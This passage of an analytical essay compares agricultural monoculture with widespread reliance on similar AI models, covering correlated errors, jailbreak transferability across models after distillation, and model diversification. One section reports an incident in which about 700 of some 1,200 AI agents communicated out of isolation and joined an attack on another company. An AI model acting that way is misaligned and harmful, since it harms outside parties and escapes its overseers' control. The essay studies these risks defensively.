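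*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven specialists including Quarterman, applied the comparison to Microsoft. It cited estimates that the Windows operating system held 94 to 97 percent of its market. Two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), Nimda and Slammer, had recently attacked millions of Windows computers. They spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

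Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. A spare computer protects its owner against a random breakdown, but if both computers run the same software, a worm that disables one can disable the other. To guard against worms, the owner needs a different kind of computer. The trade association that published the report was not a neutral party, since it had warned about software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft, but it said the group had reached its conclusions independently.

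ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) objected to the comparison, saying that "computers are not potatoes" and noting that worms had ravaged Microsoft's web server even though more websites ran on a rival, Apache. Market share alone therefore does not explain which software is hit. Variety could still have slowed those worms, even though they spread on the less common server. In Leonard's model of mixed crops, an epidemic can persist on a smaller share of susceptible hosts when each infection causes more new ones, and a worm that tries thousands of addresses an hour may need only a small minority of vulnerable machines.

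ADTmag also objected that software is not a passive host. This is a better argument against the analogy, because a software company can fix a flaw and send customers the fix within days, whereas seed companies took until 1972 to replace the susceptible corn grown in 1970.

### Harm without a blight

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, brought the farming comparison into machine learning. "Algorithmic monoculture" occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share components. They proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse on average, even if it is more accurate than anything else each member could use alone. This can happen without the unexpected shock to all members at once that is the usual worry about monoculture.

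In a small example of the result, two firms each hire one of three candidates, two good and one weak. The firms can use the same algorithm to rank the candidates, or each can use its own recruiter. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

| Position of the weak candidate | Algorithm's ranking | A recruiter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% |
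| Second | 40% | 30% |
| Last | 50% | 50% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so the weak candidate gets a job 50 percent of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires the weak candidate 20 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent of cases, the second firm hires the weak candidate if its recruiter ranked that person first, or second behind the candidate the first firm hired. The chance of that is 35 percent, which adds 28 percentage points, for a total of 48 percent. Each recruiter is worse than the algorithm, but two recruiters together do slightly better than two firms using the algorithm because the second recruiter makes a fresh judgement.

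Each firm would still buy the algorithm, because it does better with it whatever the other firm does. If the other firm uses the algorithm, a firm ends up with the weak candidate 25 percent of the time with the algorithm and about 26 percent with a recruiter. If the other firm uses a recruiter, the figures are 17 and 24 percent. Both firms therefore buy the algorithm, and each ends up with the weak candidate 25 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent if both had used recruiters.

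The loss in this example is only two percentage points, and later work suggests that small losses are typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures how bad the outcome can get in a hiring model closely based on Kleinberg and Raghavan's, and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that sharing an algorithm need not cause any loss. In its comparisons, firms did best with one shared algorithm that combined the estimates of several others. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse.

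That ranking depends on how many independent estimates of each candidate the firms have between them. Ten companies using ten different models gain very little if all the models misjudge the same people.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two models have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same inputs more often than they would be if their errors were independent. If each is wrong on 20 percent of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 percent. If both are wrong on 15 percent, consulting the second model helps much less.

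Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, taking most of their data from two leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

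| | Helm leaderboard | HuggingFace leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agreed more than the random figure | 97.5% | 100% |

The baseline is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten possible answers, whereas those on Helm have four.

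Models from the same developer agreed more, but on Helm accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. Sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while agreement was 13 or 14 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared base design about 8, compared with about 5 for higher accuracy in both models.

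A buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore end up with fairly similar models. Company names can also be a poor guide to how much models differ. On Helm, one model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

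The study came out in June 2025, so it doesn't cover the models people use now. If the link between accuracy and similar errors has held, today's models should be more alike in their errors than the models in the study were. That is an extrapolation, and the link may have a simpler cause. Very accurate models miss few questions, and those may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer.

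Correlated errors matter most when one model checks another. Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

They also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been only 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random, and 75 percent if they had all used one model.

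The contrast between 20 percent and 0.3 percent overstates the effect of shared mistakes, because the random baseline doesn't account for applicants' qualifications. Twenty independent recruiters with good judgment would also tend to reject the same unqualified people.

### How much of the agreement is real

A faulty answer key can make good models look as if they share a weakness. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong answers, the most popular one would have attracted about 23 percent of them on average. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent. On one question all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. Some of this near-unanimity occurred because the test was flawed.

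Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a broader objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models, and researchers have to choose that baseline. Garg had co-written the study of 350 models and Raghavan the 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture, so both were re-examining conclusions they had helped to establish.

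Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose two models each get 90 percent of the questions right on the easy half of a test and 10 percent right on the hard half. Both score 50 percent overall. A baseline that uses only these scores predicts that the models will be both right or both wrong on 50 percent of the questions. The true figure is 82 percent, even if the models' results on each question are independent.

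Kim and colleagues' measure avoids the simplest form of this problem because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. But it assumes that a model is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers to a question. Jo and colleagues gave each answer its own difficulty, so that a wrong answer most models choose counts as hard to reject. With this change, nearly all the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

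Some excess agreement remained among the models on HuggingFace. These models formed two groups, which matched their developers and model families more closely than their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models, but they cannot tell whether it exists among the models on Helm.

The uncertainty about Helm comes partly from a second choice, the set of models to study. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, although they probably have similar designs and training data. The similarity appeared once the analysis included other companies' models. The same happened with 40 simple prediction programs of one type, which estimated whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Within a set of similar models, any question they all fail just looks hard. Similarly,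 if every plant in a field were diseased, a plant pathologist would find it difficult to distinguish a weak cultivar from a severe epidemic without a second cultivar for comparison.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a complicated enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. So a study that finds no excess agreement may have used a baseline too flexible to reveal any.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. To learn whether models resemble each other because they have common origins, it makes sense to adjust for question difficulty first. A hospital that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes should not make that adjustment, because a question both models get wrong is a gap in its protection whatever the reason. Similarly, other potato varieties in Ireland failed along with the Lumper, and being unrelated to it would not have made them more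 useful to farmers. For the hospital's purpose, Kim and colleagues' raw figures are still informative, except where the test was wrong.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compare the worry about monoculture with the opposite worry, that a person's fate depends on which model a firm happens to use. Research on "model multiplicity" has found that many models can be about equally accurate at a task and still decide individual cases differently, which could not happen in a strict monoculture. Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt (the instructions given to the model), and found results between these two extremes. The models were similar, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Changing the prompt was enough to make even a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

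This result is more reassuring than the one from the simulated job market, in which a fifth of applicants got no interviews. The two may differ because each simulated firm had to reject three-quarters of its applicants, which makes it much more likely that someone is rejected by every firm.

Theory also suggests that shared training data causes only some kinds of joint failure. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider several models trained separately on the same data. Errors that come from randomness in training may well fall on different cases in different models. But if the data contains no examples of some small group of people, none of the models can learn to judge that group correctly. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, for instance, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a sample of 3,000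 has a 5 percent chance.

### Attacks that work on several models

Unlike a benchmark question, an attacker's input is designed to defeat a particular model. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wording that gets past the refusal. If the same wording works on many models, an attacker who finds it can misuse all of them.

Researchers have usually measured either how easily an attack breaks one model or how well an attack designed for one model works on others. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead count the distinct attacks needed to compromise a whole pool of models, or some chosen share of it, and divide that number by the size of the pool. They call the result systemic adversarial robustness. A pool of eight models scores one-eighth if a single attack breaks them all and 1 if each model requires a different attack.

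They first tried the measure on three pools of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. The programs in the first pool differed only in their random starting points, those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third had different designs as well. The third pool was considerably harder to compromise than the other two. When the researchers then trained the programs in that pool on the answers of a single "teacher" program, it took fewer attacks to compromise 85 percent of them, although each program was about as hard to break individually as before.

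The experiments with language models used the same idea. The researchers took existing models and trained them on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and then on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Before and after each step, they estimated how many attacks it would take to compromise every model in the pool. The table gives the averages.

| Pool | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs as well |
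|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models, from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Both pools became easier to compromise. Most of the change in the larger pool came with the first teacher, while nearly all of the change in the smaller pool came with the second. Even after both rounds of training, an attacker would have needed almost four attacks on average to compromise all eight models, so their weaknesses overlapped only partly.

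The experiment has no comparison pool in which each model received a similar amount of training from a different source. Further training of any kind might make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that alone would reduce the number of attacks. In a separate pool of ten small models, the systemic score fell by 15 percent, while the models' individual resistance to attack fell by 5 percent. This suggests that individual weakening explains only part of the change. A model that complies with a plainly worded harmful request also counts as compromised without any attack, which can lower the score too.

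The counts are estimates, because finding the true minimum number of attacks is impractical. The researchers instead used a step-by-step search that can overstate this number but not understate it. The paper calls the second teacher Claude Opus 4.6 in some places and 4.5 in others, and it gives two different figures for how many harmful requests the researchers tested. Anyone can download and modify the models studied, and the search used a kind of access that outsiders do not have to commercial services, so it is uncertain whether commercial chatbots would show the same pattern.

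### Distillation and the Texas cytoplasm

Training one model on the outputs of another, called distillation, has much in common with the use of cms-T in corn. Both let companies add something valuable to an existing product, and both give products that differ in most respects a component from the same source. A seed company that adopted cms-T saved on detasseling and kept its inbred lines otherwise almost unchanged. A developer who distils a strong model into a weaker one improves the weaker model's abilities while keeping its design and much of its earlier training.

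The shared component may also carry a weakness that ordinary testing misses. Corn with cms-T grew normally until it was exposed to a fungus whose toxin harmed it. Cloud and colleagues, cited by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, found that distillation can pass on traits not visible in the training data. A developer that tests only its own distilled model would also not learn that the same attack works on a competitor's model.

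But the evidence for cms-T was much stronger, because Worf and Arny compared inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the same models with and without the shared component, but the models with it had also received extra training. An equivalent experiment would give every model the same amount of extra training and vary only whether the examples came from one teacher or many.

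The effect is also smaller in AI models. Race T could attack every cms-T plant, whereas distillation passes on a teacher's behaviour imperfectly, and models with different designs may learn different things from the same examples. The drop from 5.41 attacks to 3.82 indicates a partly shared weakness. If the models had shared it as fully as cms-T plants did, the number would have fallen to about one.

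Corn plants inherited their weakness with the cms-T cytoplasm, and a distilled model can acquire its teacher's weaknesses during training. The corn epidemic then spread from plant to plant, but none of these experiments involved an attack that passed from one model to another. Because an attacker has to send the attack to each model, it is more like a common shock than an epidemic.

### How concentrated use is

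The number of available models is a poor guide to how varied their use is. One HuggingFace leaderboard listed more than 2,000 models in 2025, but a few of them could still handle most of the work. Kim and colleagues' averages give every pair of models the same weight, regardless of how many people use them. The studies of correlated errors therefore cannot establish whether AI use is as concentrated on a few models as computer use was on Windows in 2003.

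There is better evidence that many models derive from the same few. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, developers routinely train open models on the outputs of a few leading ones. DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Qwen and Llama, two model families from other companies. Outside programmers have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. A firm could choose any of these to avoid depending on DeepSeek or Anthropic and still depend indirectly on one of their models.

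The benefit of spreading use across models depends on how alike the models are. Suppose every model gets a certain question wrong and always gives the same answer to it, and any two different models give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the average on Helm. If five models have equal shares of use, two randomly chosen users will get the same wrong answer 68 percent of the time. If one model has 60 percent of use and four have 10 percent each, the figure rises to 76 percent. With the lower HuggingFace average of 42 percent, the two figures are 54 and 65 percent. Spreading use more evenly helps in both cases, but even if every user had a different model, two users would still get the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time at the Helm average and 42 percent at the HuggingFace average.

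Similar models can also lead their users to make the same choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which people and language models played coordination games. When the rules rewarded players for choosing differently from one another, people did so, but the language models kept making similar choices. The paper also simulates a freight market in which language models act for the shippers. On the first day, the models' choices were as concentrated as earlier theory would predict. Prices, capacities and ratings then responded to those choices, and the market's institutions, not the mix of models, determined whether the concentration lasted.

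## What deliberate diversification of AI models could achieve

Language models from different companies share some weaknesses, so buying from several suppliers does not guarantee much protection. Deliberate diversification means choosing models that fail in different ways. The crop cases suggest four questions to ask before paying for it. Do failures spread from one model to another, or does a shared cause make them all fail? Do attackers adapt to the models in use? Do the alternatives fail differently? How fast can users switch when a model goes wrong?

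### What a second model changes

Suppose half the users of a service rely on model A and half on model B, and each model has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. The chance that at least one fails is 1.99 percent, nearly double the 1 percent chance with a single model.

If the failures have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means the models fail independently and 1 means they always fail together, the chance that both fail is 0.01² + (0.6 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.60 percent.

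| | All users affected | Half of users affected | Some users affected | Average share of users affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one model | 1.00% | 0% | 1.00% | 1% |
| Two models, independent failures | 0.01% | 1.98% | 1.99% | 1% |
| Two models, correlation of 0.6 | 0.60% | 0.79% | 1.40% | 1% |

The second model leaves the average loss unchanged, but makes total failures rarer and partial failures more common. This is worthwhile if a total failure is more than twice as bad as a partial one. It often is, because when half of a city's hospitals lose a system, the other half can take some of their patients. If a total failure is five times as bad as a partial one, two independent models reduce the average harm by 59 percent. If the models' failures have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 24 percent.

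### Failures that spread between models

The two-model calculation treats failure as a common shock. Most familiar model failures fit that description, since an outage or a faulty update reaches every user of the model directly. In these cases, diversity limits the damage only if some models withstand the shock, and dilution adds no further benefit.

Failures may spread more like a disease among AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during a test when they should have been working in isolation. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, and plans and methods spread from agent to agent. But in a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators,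 attributes most of the activity to a single internal model and roughly 5 percent to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on copies of one model probably also shared a disposition to join the attack.

The incident is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations, because there was no comparable group of agents built on unrelated models. Including such agents might have slowed the spread, much as resistant plants do in a field, if they would have ignored the messages, but it would have made no difference if they would have joined just as readily.

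Errors can also pass between models through training data, because developers train new models on internet text that includes the output of earlier ones. Repeated training on AI-written text can make models steadily worse, and researchers call a resulting decline towards a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas "knowledge collapse". Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models resists this decline better than a single one.

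The researchers trained a small open model on a fixed amount of Wikipedia text. The model then wrote new text, which became its training data for the next round, and this continued for ten rounds. In other runs, the researchers split the same amount of text among 2, 4 or 16 copies of the model. After each round they pooled everything the copies had written, shuffled it and split it among them again. They measured how well the models could predict real Wikipedia text that they had not seen in training.

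The single model did best only if the process stopped within the first few rounds. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the best average. Groups of 16 started badly because each copy had so little text to learn from, but improved as the rounds went on. When Hodel and West used a larger model, the single model and the pairs declined faster, so the advantage of diversity grew. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with genuine text in each round slowed the decline, but diversity had a larger effect.

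These models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and their diversity came from giving each copy different text. Large AI companies train on much of the same internet, so adding another company's model may not have the same effect. The experiment also held the total amount of text constant, so each copy in a group of 16 trained on a sixteenth as much machine-written text per round as the single model did. That alone may have slowed its decline.

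### Attackers who adapt

Unlike outages, attackers adapt when a model is changed. Pathogen races that can infect several cultivars may stay rare in a mixture if they reproduce less well, but attackers on AI models face no obvious equivalent of that penalty. They can deliberately search for an attack that works on several models, and they lose nothing by keeping it once they find it.

Diversity can still make attackers' work harder. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues needed almost four attacks on average to compromise all eight models in their larger pool. This is a modest obstacle if attackers share what they find, because anyone can then copy the attacks freely.

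Whether a second model helps also depends on how an organisation connects it to the first. Suppose the 1 percent in the two-model example is the chance that a fraudulent request gets past a model. If both models must approve a payment, the request succeeds only when both fail, which happens 0.01 percent of the time if failures are independent and 0.60 percent if their correlation is 0.6. But if each model can open the same confidential files, an attacker who sends the request to both needs only one to fail. The chance of a breach is then 1.99 percent with independent failures and 1.40 percent with a correlation of 0.6, both higher than the 1 percent with one model.

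One weak model can therefore be enough for a breach. If model A fails 1 percent of the time and model B fails 5 percent of the time, the files are at least as exposed as with B alone. In a crop mixture, a susceptible plant mostly endangers itself and its neighbours, and resistant plants farther away still produce grain. Organisations can reproduce that separation by giving each model access only to the data its task requires.

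### Independent programs that failed together

Long before language models existed, software engineers began testing whether separately designed programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all of them and takes the majority answer. The calculations behind the method assumed that the programs would fail independently.

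*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

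Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Several of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Using two universities did not prevent shared faults, since every one found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be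 harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same parts. They caution that they studied a single small problem, and that N-version programming may still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to coding agents running on 23 models and asked for programs in three computer languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. More than half of these programs never failed in a million further tests, but at least two programs failed together on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points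 instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million tests for a single program to 131 for a group. This two-thirds reduction is less impressive than it looks, because one very poor program accounted for more than half of all failures (10,469), and any two sound programs could outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, most likely because two of their three members contained the same mistake and formed a majority.

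A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found smaller gains. It used 12 models to write programs for 224 problems, and counted a program as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

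It is hard to check in advance whether two good models fail independently, because joint failures should be very rare. In the two-model example, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a joint failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.01 percent. If each system failed once in a million uses, the same check would take about three trillion trials. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues for this reason that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

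Buyers can test for more common errors, and the results are more informative than the suppliers' names. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI to write, protect and test software, describes supplier names as weak evidence that models are independent. It recommends measuring the correlation between models' errors directly and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes, because an update could make two models more alike without any announcement.

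### Mixing models in one workflow

An organisation can give several models the same task and compare their answers. The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, but this can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote missed some of these correct answers because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

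Differences in quality also matter, since several mediocre models can outvote a good one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared three different models of similar accuracy with three separate answers from the best single model. The mixed group did better by about 2.7 percentage points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 across its members and 0.80 across repeated answers from one model. The paper describes the benefit as supported under these conditions but not yet established more generally.

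Comparing models' answers may be more useful for finding errors than for correcting them. If the correlation between two models' failures is 0.6, model B is right in about 40 percent of the cases in which model A fails, and a disagreement would reveal those failures. The figure is 57 percent at the correlation of 0.42 and 99 percent if failures are independent. Someone still has to decide which model is right. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) advises keeping the models' answers separate until all have responded, then resolving the disagreements. Its automatic method for choosing between seven models was right 96.2 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the best model. Always choosing a correct answer when one was available would have reached 99.8 percent, so the method captured about a fifth of the possible gain.

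Running several copies of one model and instructing them to differ is cheaper than diversifying models, but models are not good at following that instruction. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When the rules rewarded a pair for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for two people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies. Asking a model to list many possible answers and then choose one at random also reduced matches.

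The same experiment shows a drawback of mixing models. When the rules rewarded matching answers, copies of one model matched 72 percent of the time, far more often than people did. Pairing different models lowered this rate. A company whose agents have to agree on a file format or a meeting place may do better with a single model.

### Using different models in different organisations

Organisations that each use one model, but not all the same one, are like a mosaic of fields planted with different cultivars. This variety can keep banks or hospitals from all failing on the same day without requiring any of them to run two systems. However, a bank faces the same 1 percent chance of failure whichever of two equally good models it picks. Most of the benefit of variety goes to its customers and the rest of the economy, so the bank has little reason to accept a worse model to provide it.

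Adding a weaker model can also cancel out much of the benefit. Suppose that all users rely on model A, which fails 1 percent of the time, and half of them move to model B, which fails 2 percent of the time. The average loss rises from 1 to 1.5 percent. If the failures were independent, the chance of all users being affected at once would fall from 1 percent to 0.02 percent. With a correlation of 0.6, it would fall only to about 0.86 percent, so the average loss would rise by half in exchange for a small reduction in the chance of total failure.

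A single model is easier to audit and repair than several, because inspectors can concentrate on one system and its developer can correct a flaw for all users at once. With five models, inspectors have to divide their time, and five developers may each need to find and fix the flaw. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination may be easier to detect if all firms hire through one algorithm, because the results follow directly from one ranking. When firms use different algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

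But central repair is also risky, since a faulty update reaches everyone at once. Developers can reduce that risk by releasing an update to a small share of users first, which preserves a little diversity during the test.

### Rotation and tested reserves

In Niigata's rice multiline, races of the blast fungus that could attack a resistant line dwindled while that line was out of use. Rotating AI models would probably work less well against attackers, because a fungus that loses its host leaves fewer descendants, while an attacker can save a successful attack and try it again when the old model returns. Rotation would help mainly if the developer had repaired the model in the meantime.

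If all organisations rotated models on the same schedule, they would all depend on one model at a time. Staggered schedules would avoid this, because different organisations would be using different models at the same time. The more practical benefit of rotation is that staff get used to switching, and organisations have a recent record of how each model performs on real work.

A tested reserve offers some of the same benefits with less loss of accuracy. The organisation uses its best model every day and keeps another ready in case the first fails. American seed companies had such a reserve in 1970 but didn't have enough seed for the whole country until 1972. Switching models doesn't require a growing season, but it takes time to notice the failure, check that the replacement does the job, and adapt instructions and connected programs to it.

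Suppose a model gives faulty answers for 30 days before its developer repairs it. An organisation that notices after two days and needs one day to switch to a backup model avoids 27 of the 30 days, or 90 percent of the harm. If it needs three weeks to test a replacement, it avoids only seven days. Switching helps only if the backup is not faulty at the same time. If the two models' failures have a correlation of 0.6, the backup is also faulty in about 60 percent of cases, and the prompt switch prevents only about 36 percent of the harm on average.

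Capacity may limit a switch too. If a model with 60 percent of all users fails, its competitors would have to serve two and a half times their usual number to replace it fully. A reserve that works for one firm may therefore not work for an entire industry, unless firms have chosen different reserves or arranged capacity in advance. A reserve also doesn't help if nobody notices the error. An organisation can reduce the risk of unnoticed errors by running the reserve on a small sample of daily work and examining the cases where the two models disagree. This also tests the reserve regularly.

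### The argument for one combined model

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm can match a varied set if it is an ensemble, which combines several algorithms' estimates. In principle, an ensemble could exactly reproduce the decisions each separate algorithm would have made. It can also do better, because it uses all the estimates for every decision, whereas a firm with its own algorithm uses only one. This is a good objection to the assumption that accuracy requires every firm to use a different system.

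An ensemble still needs diversity, but keeps it among its own components. Hedden and Raghavan also acknowledge that building one may be impractical. For example, one employer might give applicants a personality test and another might examine their social media, but a central designer might decide that neither was worth the expense. They expect competition to limit the damage from a shared system, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom that system has overlooked.

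The comparison concerns the quality of decisions, where pooling estimates helps. An ensemble gives less protection against an outage or an attack on the ensemble itself. If every hospital relied on the same service to combine ten models, a fault in that service could cut off every hospital even though all ten models were working.

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture is that it may explore too little. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, with each person taking the option that had the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, a run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option before learning its true quality. Dividing people into groups with separate records made it more likely that society as a whole would identify the better option. A shared system could solve this by sometimes recommending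 uncertain options, but its users might not want to try a restaurant or a job candidate for the benefit of later users.

### Policy proposals

The most drastic proposal, which Hedden and Raghavan quote from earlier critics of monoculture, is to make it illegal for one company or its algorithm "to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending". The main aim is to stop one system from shutting the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without work however many algorithms employers use, although they may be different people. This reply is less persuasive for lending, where a second lender's judgement could increase the number of loans.

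A limit on market share would also be a crude way to prevent joint failures. Five companies, each with a fifth of the market, would satisfy it even if all five had trained their models on the outputs of the same teacher model.

Hedden and Raghavan report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel prefers that individual firms add some randomness when deciding which applicants to consider. This could give borderline applicants a chance without requiring employers to buy different systems. It would not protect employers from an outage or a security flaw in a model they all used.

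Other proposals leave the choice of model to the organisation and ask it to examine the risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report supported by the Australian government, lists six ways that groups of AI agents can fail. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The report offers methods for identifying and analysing such risks, but leaves organisations to decide which are acceptable and how to respond.

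In its explanatory article *Scaling Sameness*, Australia's Gradient Institute advises regulators and managers to check where models come from and how different they really are, and to treat unanimous agreement on unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign. It also recommends human review and checks based on fixed rules, since a second language model may have the same blind spots as the first. The institute acknowledges that greater diversity may make individual agents less consistent or efficient.

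*Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further for software development. Its framework requires different models to write and check a program, and regular measurement of how much their errors overlap. This resembles Denmark's rule that barley mixtures contain several sources of mildew resistance. Danish officials could specify the resistance they wanted because breeders knew which genes each barley carried. AI developers have no comparable list of their models' weaknesses, so a rule for AI would have to rely on tests for failures that people already know how to look for.
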